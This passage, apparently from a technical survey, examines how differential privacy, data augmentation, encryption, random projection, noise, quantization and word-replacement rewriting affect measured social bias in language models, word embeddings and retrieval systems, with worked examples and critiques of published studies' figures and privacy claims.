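Srivastava and colleagues also combined DP with CDA, using a list of 248 gendered words, and bias fell on all six of their measures. In one comparison, the average difference in toxicity between paired prompts was 0.098 with DP alone (ε = 50), 0.065 with DP and CDA, and 0.027 with neither. CDA therefore undid somewhat less than half of the increase from DP. DP tended to increase bias less when the team augmented a larger share of the text. The correlation between that share and the increase in bias was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words in the output but only −0.28 for negative sentiment, and each correlation was calculated from only five settings.

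The noisy count shows why the two methods work well together. Adding a swapped copy of every sentence brings the counts of *nurse* near *she* and near *he* to 11,000 each. One person can now affect two counts, so the scale of the noise doubles to 20, but that is still small compared with 11,000. The swap helps *midwife* even more, raising its count near *he* from 5 to 505, well above the noise. The swapped sentences are invented, but they give the model balanced evidence that remains clear despite the noise.

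Engineers using DP-SGD can easily forget to double the noise when they add a swapped copy of each sentence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that methods which repeat or overweight examples break the assumptions behind DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. If an engineer counts a sentence and its swapped copy as separate records, ε = 3 for each record can mean ε = 6 for the person who wrote the original.

CDA can easily swap *he* and *she*, but stereotypes about race or religion are harder to counter this way because they often depend on whole phrases with no obvious opposite. Even without DP, CDA did not reduce bias consistently in Matzken and colleagues' experiment. It lowered the BEC-Pro score from 59.1 to 55.1 but raised the SEAT effect from 0.2 to 0.3.

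### Toxicity classifiers that improved on one measure and worsened on another

In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied programs that decide whether an online comment is toxic. These programs often flag harmless comments just because they mention a minority. The team fine-tuned the last three layers of BERT on two collections of comments, one from a Jigsaw competition and one from the University of California, Berkeley. They used values of ε from 0.5 to 9 and ran each experiment three times.

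The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The next table shows how much lower the AUC was after training at ε = 0.5 than after ordinary training.

| Comments that mention | Fall in AUC, Jigsaw | Fall in AUC, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone or no one (all comments) | 0.074 | 0.065 |
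| Men | 0.097 | 0.081 |
| Women | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| Transgender people | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| White people | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Black people | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Asian people | 0.016 | 0.069 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that DP makes the classifiers more biased. Accuracy fell for every group, but it fell for comments in general too, and six of the twelve group figures are smaller than the overall fall for the same collection. The largest losses were for comments about men. Comments about transgender people, the rarest kind in the Jigsaw training data, lost the least there, which is the reverse of what the experiment with handwritten digits would suggest. (The Jigsaw test data had only 26 toxic comments about them, so that figure is uncertain.)

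A related measure gives better evidence of harm. It is the probability that a toxic comment that doesn't mention the group scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions it. On the Jigsaw data it fell by 0.098 for Black people, the largest fall of any group. A website that used the private classifier would be more likely to delete harmless comments about Black people while leaving toxic comments about other subjects.

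The private classifiers looked fairer on another popular measure, equalized odds, which compares a group with everyone else on the share of toxic comments the classifier catches and the share of harmless comments it wrongly flags. A score of 1 means no difference. For comments about Black people in the Jigsaw data, the score rose from 0.78 without privacy to 0.90 at ε = 0.5. A private model had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of group and collection.

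Islam and colleagues attribute this improvement to the classifiers catching fewer toxic comments. At ε = 0.5, the share caught fell from 81% to 64% on the Jigsaw data and from 62% to 37% on the Berkeley data. As the share fell for each group, the differences between groups shrank. A classifier that flagged no comments would have perfectly equalized odds, so the measure is useful only alongside the underlying rates.

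### A model private from the start

The GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 and BERT models had all learned from ordinary text in an earlier stage, called pretraining, so any stereotypes from that stage were already in place when private fine-tuning began. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) makes the equivalent point about privacy, that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data and a model may still reveal personal details it memorized earlier.

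Google used DP-SGD for the whole of pretraining to build VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. It has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but the guarantee does not cover everything one person wrote, which may fill many sequences. To keep the noise from overwhelming the text, Google used about 518,000 sequences in each batch. A pattern found in 1% of them recurs about 5,000 times per batch, while any single sequence contributes at most 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. Given the beginnings of about a million training passages, the model completed none of them from memory. Every earlier Gemma model had memorized some.

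*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma with two ordinary models, a Gemma 3 of the same size and a Gemma 2 twice as large. The figures below are the percentage of items on which each model preferred the stereotyped sentence. In WinoBias sentences, a pronoun refers to someone with a stereotyped job.

| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
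|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, meaning needed | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar enough | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma was closest to the neutral 50% on every test except the last. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that differential privacy weakens learned associations between groups and stereotypes, which matter more when a reader needs knowledge of the world to tell whom a pronoun refers to than when the grammar makes it clear.

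The last row doesn't fit this explanation well. A model that relied on grammar alone would choose the stereotyped pronoun about 50% of the time. VaultGemma chose it 62% of the time, as often as the ordinary models did, so it still associates jobs with genders, at least in some sentences. Each WinoBias score also comes from only 396 items, so its standard error is about 2.5 points. On StereoSet's missing-word items about gender, VaultGemma and Gemma 3 scored almost the same (69.4% and 69.9%).

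When the models wrote text, the results depended on the prompts. On one set, the average gap between how respectfully VaultGemma wrote about men and about women was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for Gemma 3. On a second set, the gap was 2.4 points for VaultGemma and 0.9 for Gemma 3. VaultGemma still wrote less toxic text on the second set, and its toxicity gap between prompts about Black and white people was 0.8 points, compared with about 2 for each of the other models.

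The team also asked the models to predict income, reoffending and credit risk from tables of personal data, and to answer multiple-choice questions about people. These tests revealed little, because the models could hardly do the tasks. VaultGemma answered 31% to 36% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 33%. On the income data, Gemma 3's best accuracy was 66%, with a gap of 8 points between white and Black people in how often it predicted a high income. With the same number of examples, chosen in the same way, VaultGemma had a gap of only 3 points, but its accuracy was 54%, and guessing would give 50%.

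### Why the results differ

VaultGemma's scores may be closer to neutral partly because it is a weak model for its time. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues put its ability at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. Tenorio and colleagues found that it preferred meaningful sentences to nonsense almost as often as the others did on StereoSet's missing-word test (97.0% compared with 97.2%). But models of very different ability can pass that check, because it only requires easy distinctions such as telling *soft* from *fish*.

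Ramesh and colleagues found other signs of incomplete learning. Private fine-tuning flattened models' predictions, spreading probability over more possible next words. Flattening alone need not lower a stereotype score, which depends only on which option is more likely. If the probabilities of *soft* and *determined* change from 6% and 2% to 4% and 3%, the stereotypical *soft* is still more likely. Since VaultGemma scored lower, the order must have changed on some items. Ramesh and colleagues saw the order change on text about subjects that were new to their models, but not on text from the original pretraining. This is consistent with private fine-tuning leaving old stereotypes in place while making it harder for models to learn anything new.

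They also measured how often a fact must appear in the training text for a private model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the text. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even those that occurred 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. Their training set was tiny, and with the large batches used for VaultGemma the threshold would be a far smaller share of the text. But the experiment shows that a private model can fail to learn an association that isn't rare. Depending on the text, that association might be a stereotype or the evidence against it.

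A fairer comparison would use models of equal ability. For instance, researchers could stop ordinary training early, when the model reaches the same perplexity as the private one, and then test both for bias. Any remaining difference would be due to clipping and noise, not to the private model having learned less. None of the four studies made this comparison. Srivastava and colleagues did show that perplexity alone doesn't determine bias, since their models with and without CDA had similar perplexities but different biases. VaultGemma could be compared with GPT-2 XL, an ordinary model from 2019 that performs about as well on standard tests.

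None of the four studies trained word embeddings, and only the SEAT scores come from comparing vectors. The noisy count suggests that at a moderate ε, with a large text and a limit on each person's contribution, common associations such as the one between *nurse* and *she* should hardly change, while words that occur a few dozen times should end up with nearly random neighbours. A researcher could test this by training skip-gram vectors on the same text at several values of ε, then measuring bias separately for common and rare jobs, as well as harmless associations such as the one between flowers and pleasantness. If the harmless associations weaken as fast as the stereotypes as ε falls, the private vectors have become less accurate rather than fairer.

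## Does adding noise to vectors or scrambling them remove the bias?

Adding noise to vectors or scrambling them mostly leaves the bias in place. Private training changes what a model learns, but rotation, encryption and added noise are applied to finished vectors, usually to stop a database company from recovering the text. The protected vectors must still work for search, so most of these methods keep similar texts close together. This also preserves biased associations, such as the one between *nurse* and *she*. Random noise is a partial exception. It can lower some bias scores considerably, but it also weakens harmless associations.

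### Rotation and encryption

A simple way to disguise a set of vectors is to apply the same secret rotation to all of them. In an invented two-dimensional example, *nurse* is at (0.6, 0.8), *she* at (0.8, 0.6) and *he* at (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product, which is 0.96 for *nurse* and *she* and 0.60 for *nurse* and *he*. A quarter turn changes (x, y) to (−y, x), which moves *nurse* to (−0.8, 0.6), *she* to (−0.6, 0.8) and *he* to (0, 1). Every coordinate has changed, but the cosines are still 0.96 and 0.60.

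The same holds in any number of dimensions. Rotating a vector means multiplying it by a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix I, so

(Rv) · (Rw) = vᵀRᵀRw = v · w

A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so the rotation leaves every length and cosine unchanged. WEAT uses only cosines, so its test statistic, effect size and p-value stay exactly the same, as does any ranking of job applicants.

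Rotation is not very secure either. *SHARD* (2026) describes it as a popular lightweight protection and shows how to break it. To work out the rotation, an attacker needs the original vectors for some of the texts, and the number needed is about half the number of dimensions in each vector. The attack then identified 99.8% of paragraphs when the reference collection overlapped the hidden one.

Homomorphic encryption is much harder to break, because it lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. In *GoldenRetriever* (2026), the user encrypts the query vector, and the server computes its dot product with every stored document vector without learning the query. The scores match the ordinary cosines apart from small approximation errors. If an unencrypted search gives women's biographies an average score of 0.52 and men's 0.56, that gap remains in the encrypted search. Encrypting everything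 can be extremely slow. *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully homomorphic schemes take nearly two days to answer one query over 4,096 items. *GoldenRetriever* reduces the work by leaving the document vectors unencrypted.

Some encryption can hide a bias from a tester without removing it. The scheme in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) makes the distances between stored vectors meaningless, but preserves the distance from an encrypted query to each stored vector. A tester who ran WEAT on the stored vectors would probably find no bias, but searches would still return much the same biased ranking. To detect the bias, the tester has to send queries and look at the results.

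*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) treats preserving similarity and keeping vectors confidential as separate properties. Fairness is a third. Confidentiality can also fail for reasons unrelated to the vectors' contents. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied servers that can see which encrypted records are returned together in search results. Given the categories of 1% of the records, such a server could infer the categories of the rest with up to 84% accuracy.

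Other transformations preserve angles only roughly. In the method by He and colleagues, the user embeds a query with a local model, then converts the result into an approximation of the provider's own vectors, using a map learned from harmless texts. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) notes that a similar map preserves cosines only if it is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. The conversion could therefore raise or lower a bias score. But there is little reason to expect a large change, because recall among the top 100 results generally fell by less than 5%, so the searches still found most of the same documents.

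### Random projection

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, multiply every document vector and every query by the same random matrix R. It has k rows, and its entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. With k = 100, a vector of 2,048 numbers becomes one of 100. That much compression must distort some angles, but usually not by much. If the original cosine is ρ, the expected cosine after projection is about

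ρ × (1 − (1 − ρ²) / 2k)

Yao and colleagues use 1 − ρ where the standard result has 1 − ρ², which makes almost no difference here. For ρ = 0.30 and k = 100, the result is 0.299. A single cosine can differ more from its original value, so two documents with similar scores can easily swap places. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (Li and Li, 2023) gives a variance of (1 − ρ²)²/k for a closely related method, or a standard deviation of about 0.09 here.

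These swaps don't systematically favour either sex. In the recruitment search described earlier, the gap between women's and men's average scores was q · d, where q is the advertisement's vector and d is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. After projection by the random matrix R, the gap is (Rq) · (Rd). RᵀR averages to the identity matrix over all choices of R, so the expected gap is still q · d. A particular matrix may widen or narrow the gap by chance, but these chance errors are a quarter as large with 1,600 rows as with 100.

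Yao and colleagues tested how much private text an attacker could extract from a system that retrieves documents and passes them to a language model. With records from the European Court of Human Rights and the language model Qwen3-4B, projection cut leakage from 21.3% to 2.1%. The answers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 97.3 to 95.4. With the smaller Llama3-1B, leakage fell from 37.9% to 2.2%, but F1 dropped from 97.2 to 66.7. The attacker could only ask questions and read the answers. The team excluded embedding inversion and attempts to recover the matrix, so the results don't show that the projected vectors are safe to publish.

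They also tested retrieval from more than 90,000 documents in HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents to answer. The average cosine between the retrieved documents and the correct ones was 0.75 with or without projection. When the team clipped the projected vectors and added noise for differential privacy at ε = 10, the average fell to 0.54.

Yao and colleagues did not measure bias. The conclusion that projection preserves stereotypes follows from the geometry and is consistent with the retrieval results. Projecting finished vectors also differs from training new ones with fewer dimensions. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (Rai, 2023) compared embeddings of different sizes and found that measured bias varied considerably, but not in a consistent direction.

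### What Gaussian noise does to a cosine

Morris and colleagues, who developed the Vec2Text attack, proposed a simple defence against it. Seputis and Langerak write it as

noisy vector = vector + λ × noise

where each entry of the noise is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number λ sets the strength.

Suppose all vectors have length 1 and 300 dimensions, and λ is 0.05. The noise adds 300 × 0.05² = 0.75 to a vector's squared length on average, so its length grows to about √1.75. The noise in one vector is unrelated to the noise in another, so their expected dot product stays the same. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, so a cosine of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.17 and one of 0.20 to about 0.11. If *nurse* was closer to *she* than to *he* before the noise, it still is on average.

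A single comparison is less reliable. Each noisy cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.047, nearly as large as the remaining gap of 0.057. If the two cosines come from separate pairs of words, the noise reverses their order about one time in five.

Averaging cancels most of this error. With 25 separate pairs at 0.30 and 25 at 0.20, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.013, less than a quarter of the gap. The pairs in WEAT share words, so their errors cancel more slowly, but longer word lists still help. A tester who knows λ can estimate the original gap by multiplying the noisy gap by 1.75.

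The same reasoning applies to people's texts. The noise vector is about 0.87 long, almost as long as the original vector, but its standard deviation in any one direction chosen in advance is only 0.05. If women's and men's biographies differ by 0.4 on average in one such direction, the noise does little to hide the difference. *SHARD* reports that strong noise ruins search rankings long before the privacy budget reaches a useful level. Noise can therefore make a search engine useless for individual queries but leave a difference between large groups easy to detect.

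Simple Gaussian noise may not be enough to protect the text either. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that protection with an attack that accounts for the noise.

Companies can also keep the vectors private and release only noisy similarity scores. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds noise to a table of cosines between all pairs of records, then adjusts the table so that some set of vectors could have produced it. The paper lists bias auditing among the uses, which makes sense only because group differences can survive the noise.

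### Why WEAT scores fall

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Invariant Approaches for Improving Word Embedding Fairness*, make the best case that noise does reduce bias. They prove that noise with no preferred direction shrinks every expected cosine:

expected cos(v + noise, w + noise) = α × cos(v, w), with α between 0 and 1

Their proof uses integrals over a sphere, but the result also follows from symmetry. If we add noise to v many times, rescale each noisy vector to length 1, and average them, the average points along v because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The average is shorter than 1 because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. In the example with 300 dimensions, its length is about 0.76, so the expected cosine between a noisy vector and any fixed vector is about 0.76 times the original cosine. If both vectors are noisy, the factor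 is squared, or about 0.57.

From this, Liao and colleagues conclude that noisy embeddings are less biased by measures based on cosine similarity. But the same proof implies that *flower* moves away from *pleasant*, and *nurse* from *hospital*. Noise weakens all associations, but a stereotype can remain just as strong relative to the others.

The WEAT effect size d partly corrects for this, because it stays the same when all the cosines shrink by the same factor. In the earlier example with *engineer* and *nurse*, multiplying the cosines by 0.57 reduces the difference between the groups from 0.16 to 0.091 and the standard deviation from 0.092 to 0.052, which leaves d at 1.75.

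In practice d does fall, because noise also adds a random error to each word's score. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 0.04, roughly what λ = 0.05 would produce with such short word lists. The standard deviation of the scores then rises from 0.052 to √(0.052² + 0.04²) = 0.066. The expected difference between the groups is still 0.091, so d falls to about 1.4. The average association with men or women is as strong as before relative to other associations, but individual words' scores vary more around it.

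Raw bias scores can also mislead when comparing embeddings with different numbers of dimensions. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) found that the direct bias score falls as the number of dimensions grows. The paper attributes this to how cosines behave, because unrelated words also become less similar.

Noise can even create a gap, because the factor α is smaller for short vectors than for long ones, and the vectors in word embeddings vary in length. Suppose *nurse* has a cosine of 0.30 with both *he* and *she*, but the vector for *he* has length 2 and the vector for *she* has length 1. If λ = 0.05 and only these two vectors get noise, the expected cosines become 0.28 and 0.23, so *nurse* is now more strongly associated with *he*. Liao and colleagues expect WEAT to fall only if the vectors' lengths are not too different. *A Neighbourhood-Aware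 Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023) warns that its method of adding noise might amplify social biases, and recommends testing the vectors before using them.

### Liao and colleagues' experiments with noise

Methods that remove one known bias need word lists for that bias. Liao and colleagues wanted a method that would also reduce biases nobody had thought to look for. Noise might do this because it affects all directions equally. They added Gaussian noise at four strengths to six published sets of word embeddings, and averaged bias scores over tests of gender, ethnicity and religion.

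The table compares the original embeddings with noisy ones at nominal settings of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Lower scores are fairer in the first three score columns. RNSB trains a classifier to separate positive from negative words, then measures how unevenly the classifier treats words for different social groups. The last column is the F1 score of a program that uses the embeddings to find names of people, places and organizations in text.

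| Embeddings | WEAT | WEAT effect size | RNSB | Name-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.381 → 0.107 | 0.813 → 0.469 | 0.047 → 0.064 | 87.7 → 82.7 |
| fastText | 0.259 → 0.067 | 0.675 → 0.348 | 0.021 → 0.084 | 88.7 → 68.7 |
| ConceptNet | 0.143 → 0.084 | 0.620 → 0.413 | 0.007 → 0.134 | 82.9 → 58.3 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 0.539 → 0.261 | 0.972 → 0.700 | 0.168 → 0.126 | 88.5 → 85.8 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.318 → 0.175 | 0.706 → 0.530 | 0.137 → 0.115 | 85.0 → 83.2 |
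| LexVec | 0.326 → 0.304 | 0.726 → 0.702 | 0.153 → 0.114 | 85.1 → 85.3 |

Noise lowered WEAT for all six. The result for GloVe trained on Wikipedia is the most favourable to Liao and colleagues. Its WEAT score halved and the other two bias scores also fell, while F1 fell by less than three points. An application that compares cosines between single words would show weaker stereotypes with these vectors.

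In every row, the effect size fell by a smaller proportion than the raw WEAT score, as expected from the shrinkage argument. For word2vec, the raw score fell by 72% and the effect size by 42%. Much of the apparent gain in fairness is therefore a change of scale.

Liao and colleagues report improvements in all cases except ConceptNet on RNSB and on RND, a measure based on distances. But in their results, RNSB also worsened for word2vec and fastText at all four noise strengths. A plausible reason is that every word gets its own random shift, so the classifier may rate one religion's name as more negative than another's by chance. The noise is fixed once the embeddings are published, so these chance differences affect every application that uses them.

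More noise did not always reduce bias, either. ConceptNet had its lowest WEAT score, 0.055, with the weakest noise. For word2vec, the strongest noise left WEAT at 0.108, about the same as in the table, but reduced F1 to 76.6. For single-word vectors from BERT, the WEAT score rose slightly at every noise strength, from 0.027 to between 0.028 and 0.034. These small changes may be due to chance.

The experiments included no harmless association, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness, as a control. The large drops in F1 for fastText and ConceptNet suggest that at least those vectors became less accurate as well as less stereotyped.

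### Is the noise private?

The privacy settings in this experiment don't amount to a guarantee. To choose the amount of noise for a given ε, an engineer must know the sensitivity, the furthest that the vectors can move when one occurrence of a word is removed from the training text. Liao and colleagues could not calculate this directly, so they estimated it as

sensitivity = log 2 / 2M

where M is the length of the longest vector. They derived it from the relation between skip-gram vectors and PMI. They showed that removing one occurrence changes a PMI value by less than log 2, and also by less than 2M times the sensitivity. Then they assumed that these two limits are about equal. But two upper limits on the change in PMI do not put an upper limit on the sensitivity, which is what differential privacy requires. Liao and colleagues call their formula a heuristic, and the true sensitivity could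 be much larger.

The formula also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying all the vectors by 10 doesn't change their cosines, but it makes M ten times as large and the noise a tenth as large, so the noise is a hundred times weaker relative to the vectors at the same nominal ε. This helps explain why ε = 0.1 cut WEAT by 72% for word2vec but by only 7% for LexVec, whose vectors are longer. The measured changes in bias are still valid as effects of noise, but they can't be attributed to a particular level of privacy.

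### Rounding vectors to one or two bits

Quantization stores each number in a vector with fewer bits, usually to save space. With one bit, only the sign remains, so (0.31, −0.02, 0.15) becomes (1, −1, 1). Liao and colleagues tested quantization as "noiseless privacy", the idea that an attacker learns less if a program has fewer possible outputs. They set ε to 1 for one-bit vectors and 2 for two-bit ones, without accounting for the number of dimensions. A vector of 800 one-bit numbers can still take 2⁸⁰⁰ different values, so under their definition ε could be as high as 800.

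They rounded the vectors during training, computing each correction from the rounded vectors and applying it to a full-precision copy. One set of embeddings came from Wikipedia and another from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries.

| Embeddings | WEAT | WEAT effect size | RNSB | Name-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, full precision | 0.310 | 0.649 | 0.260 | 81.5 |
| Wikipedia, 2 bits | 0.202 | 0.631 | 0.176 | 84.9 |
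| Wikipedia, 1 bit | 0.250 | 0.691 | 0.192 | 84.6 |
| MS MARCO, full precision | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0.203 | 70.5 |
| MS MARCO, 2 bits | 0.243 | 0.370 | 0.114 | 75.4 |
| MS MARCO, 1 bit | 0.406 | 0.439 | 0.038 | 75.5 |

Quantization had mixed effects on the bias metrics, although Liao and colleagues conclude that it improves fairness on all of them. RNSB fell in every case and F1 rose, which is a better combination than noise achieved. But WEAT doubled for the two-bit MS MARCO vectors and more than tripled for the one-bit ones, and the effect size rose slightly for the one-bit Wikipedia vectors. RND also fell sharply, but it uses distances instead of angles, so halving the length of every vector would halve RND without changing any cosine.

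Because these embeddings were trained with rounding, the results combine its effect on the vectors with its effect on learning. Rounding finished vectors is easier to analyse. Li and Li describe a method that applies a random projection and keeps only the signs. If θ is the angle between two vectors in radians, each pair of signs matches with probability

P(same sign) = 1 − θ/π

A cosine of 0.30 gives 59.7% matching signs, and a cosine of 0.20 gives 56.4%. The word that was closer before is still expected to match on more signs, and with enough signs it nearly always will.

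Tests of search quality also suggest that rounding keeps most of the similarities between texts. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), six embedding models kept most of their retrieval quality at four bits per number. One of them, BGE-large, kept 97% of its quality on one collection and 99% on another at three bits, as long as the rounding limited the influence of one unusually large coordinate. Rankings that change so little probably keep most of their bias.

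Rounding a model's internal parameters is a different operation, and its effect on bias is hard to predict. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) used 13 benchmarks and warns that rounding may amplify or suppress bias in unexpected ways. *You Never Know* (2024) also found inconsistent changes in CLIP, a family of models that embed images and text together, including in image retrieval.

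### Does noise make decisions fairer?

Noise can make a decision more equal simply by making it more random. Suppose a recruitment system gives women an average score of 0.52 and men 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, and shortlists the top 10% of a pool with equal numbers of both. If the scores are normally distributed, it picks about 16% of the men and 4% of the women. If the system ranks candidates by the dot product of their vectors with an advertisement vector of length 1, adding noise with λ = 0.05 to the candidates' vectors leaves the average scores the same but raises the standard deviation to 0.07. The system then picks about 15% of the men and 5% of the women, so women's share of the shortlist rises from 19% to 27%. With much more noise, their share would approach 50% because the selection would be almost random.

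A classifier trained on noisy vectors may behave differently, because it can adapt to the noise. Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, added noise to BERT's vectors and trained classifiers to recognize the topic of a blog post or the sentiment of a review. They report that this made the classifiers fairer in most cases. For gender and age, two accuracy gaps shrank and two grew. The gap between men and women fell from 1.6 to 0.5 points on reviews but rose from 2.2 to 2.3 on blogs. The gap between age groups fell from 1.5 to 0.1 points on blogs but rose from 0.02 to 0.3 on reviews. With only 887 blog posts in the test set, such small changes could easily be due to chance.

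The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. At ε = 0.05, the setting for the fairness tests, the noise has a scale of 20, while the numbers in the vectors lie between 0 and 1. With 768 numbers per vector, even the best possible classifier could tell two equally common classes apart only about 76% of the time, but Lyu and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy on ten blog topics.

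Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, found a separate error in the privacy analysis by Lyu and colleagues, who had calculated how much one number in the vector could change, not how much all of them could change together. Their reported ε must therefore be multiplied by the number of dimensions, so 0.05 becomes about 38.

Maheshwari and colleagues corrected the method and tested it on the online biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their occupation fell from 15.9 to 13.9 points, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.9%. A separate classifier guessed gender correctly 62% of the time from the noisy vectors, compared with 76% from ordinary ones. On tweets, the gap between African-American English and standard English fell from 26 to 21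 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

These results are better than the geometry of noise alone would suggest, probably because the encoder was trained together with the noise. When noise limits how much a vector can carry, training pushes the encoder to keep what helps identify an occupation and drop the rest, which may include some information about gender. If noise is added to finished vectors, the encoder can't adapt to it. The team also chose the fairest version of each model whose accuracy was within one point of the best, and there were more versions of the noisy models to choose from because ε could vary. Even with these advantages, about seven-eighths of the gap between the sexes remained.

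## Does rewriting text for privacy remove its stereotypes?

Rewriting can hide some clues to who wrote a text or whom it describes, but no method tested so far reliably removes stereotypes. A hospital that wants outside researchers to read its notes has to share text rather than noisy vectors. It can randomly replace words with similar ones, delete names and other identifiers, or have a language model reword everything. Each method can also be worse for some groups than others.

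### Replacing one word at a time

Feyisetan, Balle and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, add noise to vectors but release words. For each word in a text, their program looks up its vector, adds a random noise vector z, and outputs the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The noise can point in any direction, and long noise vectors are less likely than short ones:

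probability density of z ∝ e^(−ε|z|)

With a smaller ε, the noise is longer on average and the replacements are less like the original words.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the program rewrites "My aunt has diabetes" with ε = 2. The vector for *diabetes* is (4, 1) and the noise is (−0.5, 0.6), which gives (3.5, 1.6). The nearest word is *asthma*, at (3.4, 1.8). The noise for the other three words happens to be too small to change them, so the output is "My aunt has asthma".

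The method satisfies metric differential privacy. For any two texts x and x′ of the same length, and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here d(x, x′) is the sum of the distances between words in matching positions. *Diabetes* and *asthma* are 1 apart, so any output is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the aunt has diabetes as if she has asthma. If *football* is 4 away from *diabetes*, the limit for that pair is e⁸, or about 3,000. The output may therefore hide which illness the aunt has without hiding that she is ill. A stricter guarantee, with the same limit for every pair of words, would force the program to output *football* almost as often as *asthma*, which would make the text useless.

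The distances also add up across the words that differ. If *aunt* and *uncle* are 0.5 apart, the limit for "My uncle has asthma" is e³ ≈ 20, and for long texts that differ in many words it is extremely large.

The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the embedding, and Feyisetan and colleagues warn that their ε isn't comparable with ε in ordinary differential privacy. At ε = 10, a common setting, the limit for two words a distance of 1 apart is about 22,000. The team therefore chooses ε by running each word through the program 1,000 times and counting how often it comes back unchanged and how many different words come out. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs.

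### How the replacements can carry stereotypes

The program picks each replacement without using the rest of the sentence, which tends to weaken the stereotypes already in a text. Suppose *nurse* appears in 80 sentences with *she* and 20 with *he*, and the program swaps the two pronouns one time in ten. On average, the rewritten text has 74 sentences with *she* and 26 with *he*.

But the program chooses replacements from an embedding that has its own stereotypes. If reviews call female doctors *gentle* slightly more often than male ones, and the embedding places *timid* close to *gentle*, the rewritten reviews will associate women with timidity, which no reviewer mentioned. Embeddings also place European American names closer to pleasant words than they place African American names, so an adjective that replaces a name may be more flattering for one group than for the other. Nobody has measured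 how often either happens.

Some replacements are odd. *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training* (Arnold, Gröbner and Schreiner, 2024) shows three rewritings, made with ε = 10, of a sentence about an earthquake in Haiti. One changed *saying* to *iranians*. *Haiti* became *vanuatu* in one rewriting, became *cuba* in another, and stayed *haiti* in the third.

### Why some words get less protection

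Words are spread unevenly through an embedding. A little noise is enough to make another word the nearest in a crowded region, but in a sparse region the same noise often leaves the original word nearest, so the program outputs it unchanged.

With 300 dimensions and ε = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7 in any direction. The noisy vector ends up nearer to a neighbouring word than to the original only if the noise moves it more than halfway towards that neighbour. This happens about 19% of the time for a neighbour at distance 3, and about 1% of the time for one at distance 8. At the same ε, a patient whose illness has an isolated name may therefore get much less protection than one whose illness has many near-synonyms.

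*A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) warns that leaving sensitive words unchanged can cause a severe privacy breach. Its method shapes the noise to match the spread of the word vectors, which makes isolated words more likely to change.

*A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* goes further and sets the noise separately for each neighbourhood. It links two words if at least one is among the other's nearest neighbours and their lists of neighbours overlap enough. Words joined by a chain of links form a neighbourhood. Every word in neighbourhood i gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation

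σᵢ = u × Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the longest link in the neighbourhood and u is a constant calculated from ε and δ. Sparse neighbourhoods have longer links and so get more noise. The method releases the noisy vectors themselves, without turning them back into words.

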